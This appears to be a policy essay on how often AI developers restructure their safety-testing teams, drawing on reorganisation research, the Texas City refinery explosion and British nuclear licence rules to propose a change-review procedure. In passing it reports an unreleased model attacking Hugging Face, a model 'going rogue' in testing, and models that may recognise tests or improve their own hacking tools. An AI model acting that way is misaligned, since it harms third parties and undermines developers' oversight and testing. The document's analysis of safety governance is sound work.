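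Outside evaluators could hold copies of the tests, procedures and old results, so that a reorganisation inside the developer could not alter or lose them. SecureBio and Irregular already do part of this, as they have their own tests and have used some of them on successive OpenAI models. An evaluator can also keep questions secret from the developer, which keeps the answers out of a model's training. But outside evaluators also change their methods and lose staff, and Irregular's two different figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show that outside tests need version numbers as much as internal ones do.

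Outside evaluators also need enough time and the same access to each model. The UK's AI Security Institute had limited time with Astra and could not complete its tests of how easily people can monitor the model when it works as an agent. In its other tests, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. Even with last year's test, an evaluator can't repeat it if the developer now provides less of the information it depends on, so their agreement should specify the access as well as the questions.

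## How often is too often, and when restructuring helps

To judge whether it reorganises too often, a developer has to rely on the experience of other organisations and on assumptions about how quickly people recover from each change. It can't run two company structures side by side and measure the difference, as it can with the old and new versions of a safety test.

### Whether the damage adds up or compounds

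Suppose a testing team loses ten weeks of good work to each reorganisation. The team would then lose fifty weeks to five reorganisations even if they were spread over a decade, so the harm would come from their number rather than their frequency. Frequency does extra harm if the team loses more work to the fifth reorganisation than to the first, perhaps because staff have stopped believing that any arrangement will last. It also does extra harm if the fifth arrives while the team is still struggling with the fourth, and the combined strain leads to a mistake that neither would have caused alone. A company that needs five changes has reason to spread them out only if frequency does this extra harm.

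Most research doesn't separate these possibilities. The Norwegian study that linked reorganisation to defensive silence added up each agency's past reforms in several ways, one of which gave far more weight to recent ones:

score = sum of 1 ÷ (years since each reform)²

A reform one year ago counts as 1, a reform two years ago as a quarter, and a reform four years ago as a sixteenth. An agency with yearly reforms one to four years ago scores 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 = 1.42, while an agency with a single reform four years ago scores 0.06.

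Kleizen considers this weighting the most realistic, because earlier studies found that a reform's effects are strongest at the start and then fade without quite disappearing. But the survey data don't confirm it. A plain count of reforms, which ignores their dates, gave a more certain result. With that count, the agency-level factors explained 68% of the differences between agencies, compared with 60% when recent reforms counted for more. All the versions add reforms together, so none could detect whether a fifth reform did more damage than the first.

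Under this weighting, the score accumulates little when reforms come at a steady pace. The researchers treated a reform in the survey year as if it were a year old, so an agency that reformed once every year forever would approach a score of 2.64, with 2 of that coming from the two latest reforms. Several reforms close together raise the score much faster. A tester who stayed on OpenAI's Preparedness team until the end of July 2026 had seen four changes to the team's duties or the managers above it, one in 2025 and three in 2026. Each change counts as 1, so the score is 4.

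The average for the Norwegian agencies surveyed in 2016 was 0.09. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Norwegian database records formal changes to whole agencies and misses most internal ones, such as moving a dozen people between departments. Still, the study contains little or no information about a pace like OpenAI's.

### How long recovery takes

The few studies that have followed staff after a reorganisation suggest that recovery takes more than a year. In a 2001 study by Allen and colleagues, cited by Kleizen, staff felt less secure, more overloaded and less committed immediately after a round of job cuts, and were more inclined to leave. Sixteen months later, most of these measures had partly returned to their earlier levels. Moore, Grunberg and Greenberg found that the effects built up while an organisation kept changing, and that staff had partly recovered a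 year after it entered a calmer period.

These studies measured how people felt about their work, and a team's judgment could recover faster or more slowly than its morale. The two US agriculture agencies that moved to Kansas City took about two years to regain their staff numbers and productivity, and even then their staff were less experienced than before. Few studies have examined recovery after long runs of reform, and the University of Antwerp's *Repetitive reform* page lists it as the subject of a continuing project.

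A simple model shows how incomplete recovery could build up. It is an illustration, with an assumed rate of recovery. Each reorganisation causes one unit of disruption, and half of whatever disruption exists disappears every 12 months. If the company reorganises every year, disruption starts at 1, falls to 0.5 after a year and jumps to 1.5 with the next change. It then falls to 0.75 and jumps to 1.75. The peaks approach 2. If T is the number of months between changes, the peaks approach:

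peak = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5^(T/12))

| Time between changes | Just after a change | Just before the next | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 12 months | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 24 months | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Average disruption doubles when the interval between reorganisations halves, because each one causes the same total disruption at any pace. The danger in the model comes from overlap between the effects of successive reorganisations. A team that reorganises every two years has long quiet periods in which to test a new AI model properly, but a team that reorganises every six months has none, because even at its calmest it is more than twice as disrupted as it would be on the day after a single change. A team that starts to miss problems above 1.5 units of disruption needs about 19 months between changes.

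Whether restructuring is too frequent depends as much on the speed of recovery as on the time between changes. If disruption halved every six months, the total from changes six months apart would peak at 2. If it took two years to halve, the total would peak at 6.3. The assumed halving time of 12 months gives almost the same results as the Norwegian weighting for reforms between two and four years old, but nobody has derived either formula from measured recovery.

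The model also gives all changes equal weight, though replacing a team's head disrupts far fewer people than dissolving the team. And it assumes that the harm from any change eventually wears off. Staff get used to a new manager, but if they have forgotten why a threshold was set, they won't recover the reason just by waiting.

### Absenteeism, innovation and newspaper closures

The best evidence that frequent restructuring does extra harm concerns absenteeism. *Are public organizations suffering from repetitive change injury* (Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen, 2019) compared absenteeism rates at public bodies with their history of mergers, splits, new tasks and other reforms. *Repetitive reform*, by Wynen, Verhoest and colleagues, describes the sample as 34 organisations in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, between 2012 and 2016. Intense sequences of reform raised absenteeism "disproportionally",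 so a burst of changes raised it more than the same changes would have done separately.

The absenteeism study is stronger evidence than the Norwegian survey in two respects. It covers the same organisations over several years, and absence records don't depend on how candid employees are. But 34 organisations in one region are a small sample, and high absenteeism doesn't necessarily mean an organisation has overlooked dangers. The later summary suggests that the harm from repeated reform can cancel out its intended benefits. The absenteeism study can't establish that, because absence rates measure only one kind of harm and none of the benefits.

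Two years earlier, the same researchers examined whether reform makes organisations less inventive, in *More reforms, less innovation* (Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen, 2017). This matters for model testing because a team that stops experimenting will fall behind the models. The study used a 2013 survey in which the heads of 45 Flemish public bodies rated how well innovation, risk-taking, willingness to experiment and creativity described their organisation. The answers formed an index from 0 to 1, which averaged 0.67.

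The researchers scored each body's history by dividing the strength of each reform by its age in years, squaring the result, and adding up the squares. A major reform, such as absorbing part of another organisation, had a strength of 3, and a change of name had a strength of 1. A merger three years ago therefore counted the same as a name change one year ago. They then divided each body's total by the average.

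Each additional point of reform history was associated with a 0.0138-point lower score on the innovation index. A difference of one standard deviation in reform history corresponds to a difference of about 0.04 in the index, which is modest. The result was significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. One organisation had a reform score of 16, when the average was about 1, and an outlier that extreme can skew a regression on 45 observations. Wynen and colleagues report that a plain count of reforms gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the outlier explains the association. The association also remained when they lowered the innovation scores of organisations that called themselves innovative but made little use of techniques such as customer surveys.

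The survey took place only once, so it can't show which came first. Ministers may reform an organisation because it is already stuck in its ways. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain the whole result, because many reforms followed political fashion or new management ideas. *De impact van veelvuldige structurele hervormingen op publieke organisaties* (Verlinden, Van Doninck and colleagues, 2021), a Dutch-language review by members of the same group, reports that a second study outside Flanders confirmed the finding.

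*Resetting The Clock* (Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett, 1993) analysed 1,011 Finnish newspaper organisations over 193 years. New organisations generally fail more often than old ones, partly because their staff are still working out how to do their jobs. The study found that a major change made an established newspaper partly new again, so its risk of failure jumped immediately after the change and then declined. The size of the effect also depended on when in the newspaper's life the change came.

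A change also made another change of the same type more likely, and this effect too was strongest at first. Newspapers therefore tended to change again while the risk from the last change was still high. An AI developer could fall into the same pattern if managers who have just moved one safety team find it easy to move the next. But some newspapers may have changed because they were already failing, and going out of business is a different kind of failure from releasing a dangerous model.

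Asking staff how often their workplace changes may be an unreliable way to measure change. In four studies of public employees, Verlinden (2024), in *Does repeated change paradoxically undermine organizational adaptability*, found that people who had experienced more changes were less clear about their roles, had less freedom in their work and took less initiative. But chronic stress distorted how often people thought change occurred. If stressed employees notice or remember more changes, survey results will show a link between change and stress even where change did not cause the stress. The Norwegian and Flemish studies avoided this problem by counting reforms from official records.

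Van Doninck (2024), in *Avoiding repetitive change injury in the public sector*, measured chronic stress in local government staff using levels of the hormone cortisol in their hair. Uncertainty during a change was a central cause of stress, while attachment to the organisation and managers who concentrated on the practical work seemed to protect people. If uncertainty causes much of the harm, two developers that reorganise equally often could harm their staff to very different degrees. A developer could reduce uncertainty with little effort by telling a team on the day of the announcement who will run each test.

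### What reorganisation costs

Few organisations know what their reorganisations cost. The National Audit Office's *Reorganising central government* (2010) counted over 90 reorganisations of British departments and public bodies between May 2005 and June 2009. The 51 largest cost £780 million, about £15 million each and just under £200 million a year, mostly for staff, computer systems and property. It left the other 42 out of the costing because they mostly affected fewer than 20 staff or budgets under £5 million a year. Nearly every restructuring of an AI safety team described so far would fall below these limits, so a developer that kept accounts the same way would not record them.

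The auditors found little evidence of measurable benefits, but no department had set measures that could have revealed them, so benefits may have gone undetected. Three-fifths of the public bodies had not compared the costs and benefits of different options before deciding, and only a third had assessed the risks before the announcement. The total also omits some indirect costs, such as work that staff put off while they were moving. For a safety team, this kind of disruption probably does more harm than the direct expense.

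Leaders may reorganise more often when it is easy to do. A British prime minister can create or abolish a department without a new law. British governments created 25 departments between 1980 and 2009, of which 13 no longer existed by the end of that period, including two that lasted less than two years. In the United States, where creating a department takes an act of Congress, the government created two in the same period and both survived. The two systems differ in many other ways, but an AI company's chief executive faces even fewer obstacles to reorganising than a prime minister.

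The auditors proposed a "cool-off" period for departments. Most staff would stay where they were, and ministers would rely on changed reporting lines and a small support team. After two years, the government would review whether to make a permanent change. Amyas Morse, the head of the National Audit Office, also wanted "a slow down in the rate of change". Two years is a long time in AI, but a developer could try the same idea for six months. A trial reporting line is much easier to reverse than a split, provided managers treat it as a trial and still count it as a change.

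The government instead began a much larger programme, abolishing more than 260 public bodies. *Whitehall underestimates costs of scrapping quangos, says NAO* (Johnstone, 2012) reported that the transition could cost £830 million, almost twice the original estimate of £425 million. The National Audit Office's *Reorganising central government bodies* found that departments were still on course to reduce their costs.

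### The case for changing structure

In 1995 the sociologists William Barnett and Glenn Carroll separated two effects of organisational change. The process of changing takes time and breaks up working relationships, which is nearly always harmful in the short run. The content of the change is the new structure, which may be better or worse than the old one. Counting reorganisations measures only how often a company goes through the process, so a company that makes four good changes may end up safer than one that makes a single bad change.

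The content of a restructuring matters most when circumstances have changed. Deregulation and volatile interest rates had transformed the market for California savings and loan associations, which lent mainly for home purchases. Heather Haveman's 1992 study found that change could improve these firms' performance and chances of survival, particularly when they moved into businesses close to what they already knew. Their situation is a reasonable comparison for an AI developer whose models have just acquired a dangerous new ability. The finding favours changes that build on existing tests and expertise over starting again.

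Nickerson and Zenger (2002), in *Being Efficiently Fickle*, went further and argued that an organisation can benefit from switching back and forth between two structures even if nothing outside it changes. Their argument relies on people's habits and relationships changing more slowly than the organisation chart. Suppose a developer moves its testers from a separate safety team into research. For a while, they still think like outsiders and call their old teammates, but they also hear about new models early, so the company has the advantages of both arrangements. As the testers come to share the researchers' outlook, the advantages of separation fade, and moving them out again may help.

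On a scale invented for illustration, 0 represents the habits of a team that has always been separate, 10 those of a team that has always been embedded, and 5 the best mixture. Each year, the team's habits move halfway towards the end of the scale that the current structure encourages. A company that never reorganises ends up at 0 or 10, five points from the best mixture. A company that switches every year settles into a cycle between 3.3 and 6.7, never more than 1.7 points from the best mixture. If it switches every two years, the cycle widens to between 2 and 8.

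Nickerson and Zenger recognised that switching has drawbacks. Without them, this reasoning would favour switching as often as possible. The recovery model suggests that yearly switches would keep the team at between one and two units of disruption. The best interval therefore depends on how fast habits drift compared with how fast people recover, and no AI developer has measured either.

Applying the theory to safety teams has two further problems. Switching back to an earlier structure can restore old habits, but it may not restore lost knowledge, because a tester who leaves during one switch doesn't return with the next. The theory also assumes that a company must choose one structure or the other. A developer that has risk owners inside research and a separate executive who monitors them, as the EU's code of practice describes, may get much of the benefit of both without moving anyone.

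Regularity may matter as well as frequency. Klarner and Raisch (2013), in *Move to the Beat*, studied change at 67 European insurance companies between 1995 and 2004. Companies that alternated between change and stability at regular intervals performed better than those that changed irregularly. A predictable rhythm gives staff time to absorb one change and prepare for the next. Another possible explanation is that well-run companies are better at both keeping to a schedule and making money. The study also concerns business performance, not safety. OpenAI's known restructurings were irregular, with gaps from less than a month to about a year.

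### Nuclear reactors and offshore drilling

The strongest evidence that a major organisational change can be compatible with safety comes from American nuclear power. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to increase profits. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at those that were not. This comparison removes the effect of trends common to all reactors, such as better equipment or stricter rules.

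After the sales, safety improved on measures such as unplanned shutdowns, and the reactors generated more electricity. Hausman attributes this to an overlap between the goals of safety and output. A regulated utility could usually recover its costs through the prices it charged, but an independent company earned nothing while its reactor was shut down, so it had a strong reason to prevent the faults that cause shutdowns.

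An AI developer doesn't have the same incentive to prevent every danger. The company loses money at once if a model stops working, but it may lose nothing if a model gives dangerous help with biology, unless someone finds out. The reactor sales also took place under a single federal regulator, which applied the same rules and collected the same safety data before and after each sale. Hausman's study therefore suggests that one big change need not harm safety when strong outside supervision continues, but it doesn't show whether a plant could have coped with a new owner every four months.

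After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the US government sensibly gave offshore drilling safety its own bureau, to end the old agency's conflict between promoting and policing drilling. But in 2011 the Government Accountability Office added the management of federal oil and gas to its high-risk list, partly because the department in charge was reorganising so broadly while already short of trained staff.

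The new safety bureau later restructured itself, but the Government Accountability Office reported in *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) that this had done little to fix problems that predated the disaster. The bureau still used its old procedures for investigating accidents, and it gave staff no criteria for choosing among warnings, fines and other penalties.

The restructuring reversed one earlier reform. In 2011 the bureau had made its regional environmental staff report to headquarters, because investigators thought the old agency might have put drilling ahead of environmental protection. From February 2015 the staff reported to regional directors again, and the auditors found no explanation in the planning documents. The bureau may have had a good reason, but a later manager who wanted to know whether the original danger had passed would have had no written explanation to consult.

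The auditors examined procedures and did not estimate whether drilling had become more dangerous. Even so, the case suggests testing a proposal to restructure by asking whether changing who people report to would fix the problem. If investigators use an outdated manual, someone has to rewrite it whoever they report to, but if their manager benefits when they find nothing wrong, giving them a different manager may be the only cure.

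### How far this applies to AI developers

Politicians impose most reforms on public bodies, whereas AI developers choose most of their own. This should make the developers' changes less harmful, but perhaps mainly for the executives who choose them. Kleizen interviewed 15 senior managers at Belgian public organisations, who tended to describe imposed changes as frustrating and changes they had at least partly started themselves as more positive. These managers ran their organisations, so their closest counterparts at OpenAI are the executives who reorganise the company. A tester who learns from a memo that the team has a new head is in much the same position as a civil servant whose agency has just merged. Leaders who like the changes they have chosen may therefore underestimate how frustrating testers find them.

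A company can also correct a bad reorganisation much faster than a government that has to pass a law. This is an advantage if somebody checks the results, although each correction is another reorganisation.

AI developers grow much faster than the agencies in these studies, and growth makes some restructuring unavoidable. If the team of twelve grows to sixty, the number of pairs of colleagues rises from 66 to 1,770, and the team will have to divide its work. If a team has doubled in the past year, half of its members are new. They have little attachment to the old arrangement, which makes change easier, but they are also the least able to explain why the old team worked as it did.

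Rapid growth can be hard on staff even without a reorganisation. *Workplace Expansion, Long-Term Sickness Absence, and Hospital Admission* (Westerlund et al., 2004) followed 24,036 Swedish employees. Each year of large expansion at a workplace between 1991 and 1996 was associated with 7% higher odds of long-term sick leave later in the decade, which would compound to about 50% over six years. Each year of moderate expansion was associated with 9% lower odds. An AI developer that studied its own restructurings would need to separate their effects from those of hiring.

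The best argument for frequent restructuring at AI developers is that an outdated structure can be dangerous. A company that designed its safety teams around the release of finished models may have nobody in charge of a model still in training. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face came from an unreleased model, so a developer with such a gap would have been wrong to leave it open for two years to keep its structure stable. New abilities can also combine in ways that span several teams' responsibilities, as when a model improves its own hacking tools.

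But the same speed makes disruption more harmful. OpenAI published safety reports on GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and on Astra in September, then withheld GPT-6.1 later that month. A team that needs more than a year to recover from a reorganisation will have to judge several new models in that time. A government agency that reorganises may be able to delay a new policy until its staff have settled in. An AI developer can delay a model too, as OpenAI did with Astra, but every delay costs it money and may help its competitors.

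None of these studies supports a fixed limit, such as one reorganisation a year. But the evidence on recovery suggests that a second change to the same team within 12 to 18 months will usually overlap with the first, and the absenteeism study gives some reason to think the overlap does extra damage. The need to cover a danger that nobody currently handles could easily justify a second change that soon. Streamlining before a stock-market listing, which the Financial Times reported as the reason for the change to OpenAI's Preparedness team, is a much weaker justification. Developers should also count changes for each team, because a company-wide total of eight could mean that eight teams changed once or that one team changed eight times.

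## Checking a reorganisation for safety before it happens

Before restructuring, a developer can find out which duties the change might leave without an owner. Chemical companies and nuclear operators do this through a procedure called management of organisational change, in which they assess the safety effects of a reorganisation before it happens and check them afterwards. The procedure extends a habit that engineers already have with equipment. Somebody competent should work out what could go wrong before a valve on a dangerous plant is replaced, and should take similar care before the people who look after the valve are moved.

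*Managing Change in the Nuclear Industry* (2003), a report for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) better known as INSAG-18, warns that organisational changes, like engineering ones, can have major effects on safety. It was written for board members, senior executives and regulators because they make or supervise the decisions that reshape a company. The IAEA's longer guide for nuclear managers, *Managing Organizational Change in Nuclear Organizations* (2014), repeats the warning.

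### The reorganisations before the Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a drum that was too small to contain it, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found many technical failings, including that technicians had no current data sheet for the instrument that measured the level in the tower. Its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) also concluded that badly managed mergers, reorganisations and budget cuts had greatly increased the risk of a disaster.

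BP had one North American refinery in 1998 and five two years later, after merging with Amoco and buying ARCO. Amoco had run a central group for process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases rather than everyday injuries. BP disbanded the group and left most of its work to individual business units.

BP then moved the process safety staff at Texas City twice. In 2001 it combined the refinery with four chemical plants and put the safety staff into a shared services group, so they no longer reported directly to the head of the refinery. In 2003 and 2004 it dissolved the combined site and moved the safety staff into a new department under a new manager. The refinery also had five plant managers between 2001 and 2003. If their terms covered those three years, they averaged about seven months each, close to the 6.7-month average for OpenAI's heads of Preparedness.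 Weeks before the explosion, consultants told the refinery's leaders that they had "never seen an organization with such a history of leadership changes" in so short a time.

BP policy already required managers to control the safety effects of organisational changes, and the Texas City refinery had its own procedure for assessing changes to staffing and organisation. Managers discussed the big reorganisations informally but generally did not use the procedure. They did use it before giving control room operators extra duties, but failed to act effectively on what they found. An AI developer that adopted a similar procedure only on paper could make either mistake.

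The CSB judged that the disaster would have been less likely if BP had reviewed its changes to personnel, policy and organisation. The investigators knew the site well and their judgement is reasonable, but they could not test it. Even if a review had shown that process safety was losing influence at the refinery, BP might still have cut the maintenance budget.

### Licence Condition 36, step by step

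The procedure is mandatory for British nuclear operators. Condition 36 of every nuclear site licence requires the operator to "make and implement adequate arrangements to control any change" to its structure or resources that may affect safety. *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) updated in April 2026, gives the full wording. Another ONR guide for inspectors, *Organisational change* (2024), gives the detail.

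The operator starts by recording the posts, skills and staff numbers that safety requires, which the industry calls the nuclear baseline. The Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), a guide by and for the British nuclear industry, describes the baseline as a large part of the "safety case for the organisation". The baseline should describe a fully capable organisation rather than the bare minimum, and the operator should review it at least once a year. Some operators also mark the roles that only one person can fill. Inspectors look for a justification of the organisation's size and structure, because an operator that only recorded its existing arrangements could be recording a shortage.

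Managers grade a proposed change by the harm it could do if they planned it or carried it out badly. They must ignore any precautions they intend to take. Otherwise they could grade a dangerous change as minor because of safeguards that nobody has checked. Categories vary between operators, but ONR gives four as an illustration.

| Category | Possible effect if handled badly | Example | The regulator's part |
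|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major loss of safety, on the site and beyond | Merger of a nuclear operator; outsourcing much of a safety function | Must agree before the change goes ahead |
| 2 | Significant loss of safety across much of a site | Transfer of key safety responsibilities; a large cut to a safety team | Receives at least 20 working days' notice and can insist on reviewing the change |
| 3 | Minor loss of safety in one plant or department | Moving responsibilities between departments | Can inspect the operator's register and ask to review the change |
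| 4 | Little or none | Staff leaving when a project ends | Same as for category 3 |

If a change falls between two categories, the operator should choose the higher one.

Next, the operator assesses the change. Managers set out its purpose and, for larger changes, the other ways they could achieve it. They consider the risks of the new structure and of the transition, when experienced people may be too busy reorganising to do their normal work. They should usually consult the staff affected, who may be the only ones who know how they do the job. If several changes are under way, somebody also has to assess them together, because one manager may be counting on help from a team that another is about to cut. The Ministry of Defence made no combined assessment of this kind for its savings target in the years before the Nimrod fire.

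A competent person who did not propose the change then challenges the grading. For the most serious changes, the operator also seeks advice from its nuclear safety committee, and someone who fully understands the implications must give approval. ONR warns against assuming that people are competent to run this process because they are senior.

Approval usually comes with conditions. Staff may have to finish training before they take over a duty, or the operator may pause at set points to decide whether to continue. New staff can shadow the people they are replacing to find out whether the planned arrangements work. If the possible consequences are serious, the operator may keep the change reversible for a while. If there is a long delay between approval and implementation, the operator needs to check the assessment again, since other changes may have made it out of date.

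During the change, managers watch for early signs of trouble such as overtime, unfinished training and maintenance backlogs. Accident counts are a poor substitute for these signs. Before the explosion at Texas City, the site's injury rate was a third of the industry average, even though several workers had died there in the previous year. After completing a significant change, the operator reviews whether it went as intended and achieved its purpose. The operator also periodically reviews the combined effect of all its recent changes.

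ONR's strongest power is to order the operator to halt a change, after which the operator can't resume without ONR's consent. ONR expects to use this power rarely. It normally has a say in individual category 1 and 2 changes through procedures agreed with operators. These procedures have no formal legal basis of their own, so the power to halt a change gives them their force. The condition covers changes at every level, including the board and the executives. Replacing one person with an equally qualified one doesn't normally trigger the procedure, but the procedure does apply if several changes affect the same area or if the duties of the post also change.

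### Whether these checks prevent accidents

No published study appears to have compared companies that assess their reorganisations with similar companies that don't. The most direct evidence is probably the CSB's opinion about Texas City, which concerns a single refinery where BP mostly skipped the assessment.

An accident that follows an unassessed reorganisation is weak evidence that an assessment would have prevented it. In a 2002 survey that the CSB cites, only 44% of chemical processing companies covered organisational change in their procedures for managing change, so an investigator who visited a plant after an explosion would often find such a procedure missing even if it made no difference. Britain's nuclear safety record can't settle the question either, because serious nuclear accidents are too rare.

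The case for the procedure therefore rests mainly on how it works. Listing every duty with a named recipient would catch many duties that would otherwise have no owner after a split. It wouldn't stop an experienced tester from resigning over the change, and it can't recover a reason that everybody has forgotten. A developer can also check whether the procedure finds gaps in its own organisation, which is much easier than showing that the procedure prevents catastrophes.

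### David Robinson's resignation and OpenAI's response

At the start of October 2026, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, publicly urged AI companies to learn from the nuclear industry. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported that he explained his resignation in The Atlantic, writing that the company "has thrived by trial and error" but that the consequences of its inevitable failures were growing as its models became more capable. He cited its failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

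Robinson described his former colleagues as clever, hard-working people who tried to make good choices, but he complained that the company hurried from one launch to the next without taking enough care. According to Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Robinson wanted releases of frontier models to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" so that a single human mistake would not cause a disaster. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, quotes him as writing that AI companies don't know how to do this, "but other people do".

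OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures are relevant, but none concerns how the company reorganises. The last also depends on the organisation. If a restructuring leaves OpenAI with fewer people who understand its tests, the level of capability it can safely manage falls, even if it trains no new models.

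Robinson's argument, as the press reported it, was about launches and testing rather than reorganisation, so applying it to the structure of safety teams goes further than he did. The comparison with nuclear power also has limits. Nuclear operators have run reactors for decades and understand how most of them can fail, whereas an AI developer may discover a new danger only when a model shows it, so its list of safety duties will go out of date much faster. ONR accepts that companies still building their first plant may not be "right first time", and it wants their procedures to be flexible enough to let the organisation develop. That approach suits an AI developer better than the rules for a reactor that has run for 30 years.

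### Splitting a catastrophic-risk team

Suppose the team of twelve from earlier examples has hired three people who test self-improvement. All fifteen report to a head of catastrophic risk. The company now wants three leads in its research organisation to take over biology, hacking and self-improvement, and the head's post will close. The steps below adapt the British procedure to this case and use illustrative numbers. No AI developer appears to have published a similar procedure.

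**Listing the duties.** The head and the testers list everything the team did in the past year. They work from calendars, alert logs and old safety reports as well as job descriptions, and an AI system could draft the list from those records. Suppose they find 40 duties. Thirty-one each belong to a single subject and are easy to assign. Six serve all three subjects, and three are recorded only in the head's calendar. A hurried reorganisation would probably lose these nine.

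Each duty then goes to one named person, who accepts it in writing. The table shows seven of the 40.

| Duty | Recipient | Evidence that the handover worked |
|---|---|---|
| Run the biology tests | Biology lead | The lead can explain why a score of 60% is alarming and what would change that figure |
| Maintain the scaffold for all three subjects | Hacking lead | Someone who didn't build it gets it working on a new model |
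| Check whether models can recognise a test | Self-improvement lead | The other two leads receive the result and know how it affects their own tests |
| Combine findings across subjects | Risk officer outside research | In a practice case, the officer notices that a model could improve its own hacking tools |
| Recheck the assumptions in old safety reports | Risk officer outside research | The next check has a date, and the officer has the old reports |
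| Answer outside evaluators' questions | Head of safety | The evaluators know whom to call, and that person knows what they may share |
| Write a weekly summary for a department that no longer reads it | Nobody | The head of safety records why the work can stop |

Anyone named to take over a duty needs time for the work and access to the files. The Safety Directors Forum's guide includes a question about whether a change affects who may see information. The company should also add up the hours each person's duties require. If the hacking lead inherits 18 of the 40 duties alongside a full-time research job, some of them will not get done.

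Transferring key safety responsibilities would be a category 2 change at a nuclear site, and a change that involves several departments could be category 1. The company follows the rule for borderline cases and treats this split as category 1, the most serious kind. A reviewer from outside both the team and the research organisation checks the plan for missing duties and unrealistic assignments. Neither the executive who proposed the split nor the team should judge it, because the executive wants it to succeed and the team may want it to fail. The reviewer also needs enough technical knowledge to ask why a threshold is set where it is.

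The board's safety committee then approves the plan, sends it back or rejects it. Approval lets the handover begin, while the old head remains responsible for the work. At the end of the handover, the committee decides whether the new structure can take over.

The company also gives its outside evaluators 20 working days' notice, under a confidentiality agreement. The evaluators can warn the committee that a particular tester is the only person who understands a result, or that the split will interrupt a joint test. They can't veto the reorganisation. If they have no objection, they can say so early to save time.

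The three leads work in parallel with the old team for six weeks, which should include testing at least one new model. Each side writes down its judgment before seeing the other's. The old head's judgment is final until the committee approves the switch, because two people who share responsibility may each rely on the other.

A single new model is a weak test of the leads' judgment, since it may fall so far below every threshold that anyone would get it right. The company can also give each lead the evidence from six past cases, in three of which the old team found that a threshold had been crossed. The leads aren't told the verdicts or how they were split. Someone guessing by coin toss would have a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six. A mismatch doesn't prove the lead wrong, as the old team may have made a mistake, but the lead and the old head must then discuss their reasons while the old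 head is still there.

**Conditions for completion.** The committee lets the new structure take over only if:

- somebody has accepted each duty, or the head of safety has recorded why it can stop;
- the leads have retested an old model and obtained the same scores as before, within the range of chance, or used a bridging run to measure the effect of any change in method;
- every concern that staff have raised and the company has not resolved has a named person dealing with it;
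- the leads and the risk officer have completed one joint review of a model.

If the leads can't reproduce an old score, the old structure stays in place until they find out why. ONR's inspectors similarly ask boards whether they are willing to delay a programme when organisational problems arise and there is no suitable alternative.

Three months after the reorganisation, the reviewer checks whether each duty is still being carried out. Useful measures include the number of unexplained alerts, late tests, and leads who can't explain why a threshold was chosen. The reviewer should also find out who has left and speak to staff without their managers present. At six months, an outside evaluator examines the evidence behind a sample of the leads' decisions and makes an independent judgement on each. The committee then keeps the structure, changes it or reverses it. Reversal is realistic only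 if the old tools still work and the former head is still available, so the company should arrange both at the start.

Staff may need more than a year to recover from a reorganisation, so six months is too soon to declare it a success, though by then a developer can find duties that nobody is doing any more.

| Step | Timing | Staff time, in person-days |
|---|---|---|
| List and assign duties | Weeks 1 and 2 | 20 |
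| Independent review | Weeks 3 and 4 | 10 |
| Committee approval and notice to evaluators | Weeks 3 to 6 | 5 |
| Parallel working | Weeks 7 to 12 | 75 |
| Two later reviews | About weeks 25 and 38 | 20 |
| Total | | 130 |

The figure for parallel working assumes that fifteen people spend a sixth of their time on it for 30 working days. If each of them works 220 days a year, the whole procedure takes about 4% of the team's annual working time (130 of 3,300 person-days), or just under nine days per person. Even without any other benefit, it would make up for that time if it saved each person nine days of searching for files, repeating tests and working out who does what. If a developer reorganised the same team every four months, these checks would take 12% of the team's time, which might persuade executives to reorganise less often.

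### A fast route for emergencies

Twelve weeks is sometimes too long to wait, for example if the head of biology testing leaves overnight or a half-trained model shows a dangerous ability that no team covers. British nuclear operators can make temporary changes if they set a clear duration and a plan for ending them. They can either return to the old arrangement or formally decide to make the new one permanent.

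An AI developer could let its head of safety reassign a duty the same day by writing a one-page note that names the duty, the new owner and the reason. The chair of the board's safety committee would receive the note within 24 hours. The change would expire after 30 days, though the committee could agree to extend it once. When it expired, the company would either restore the old arrangement or put the change through the full procedure. If the company couldn't restore the old arrangement because the previous owner had left, the head of safety would take on the duty until the company appointed someone.

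Managers should use the fast route only to add duties or move them to a new owner, because closing a team or stopping a test can usually wait for a review. The committee should also count how often managers use the route. Two uses in a year may reflect real emergencies, but ten would suggest that managers are avoiding the full procedure because it is inconvenient.

The attack on Hugging Face could have justified such a change because somebody immediately had to take charge of monitoring models during testing. A company knows about a stock-market listing well in advance, so a listing could not justify one.

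### Objections to the procedure

The procedure delays only the reorganisation, because the old team keeps testing models until the new leads are ready, though its members lose about a sixth of their time for six weeks. Executives will still worry most about delay. OpenAI assessed three new models within twelve weeks in 2026, so a company that took twelve weeks to move a team could look very slow. The objection is stronger when the old structure is causing delays, for example because testers receive models too late to influence them. Even then, the company could give testers earlier access immediately and change the reporting lines later.

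Constantin notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for the industry to slow down and that Sam Altman has backed the plan. A company willing to slow model development for safety should be able to wait twelve weeks to reorganise.

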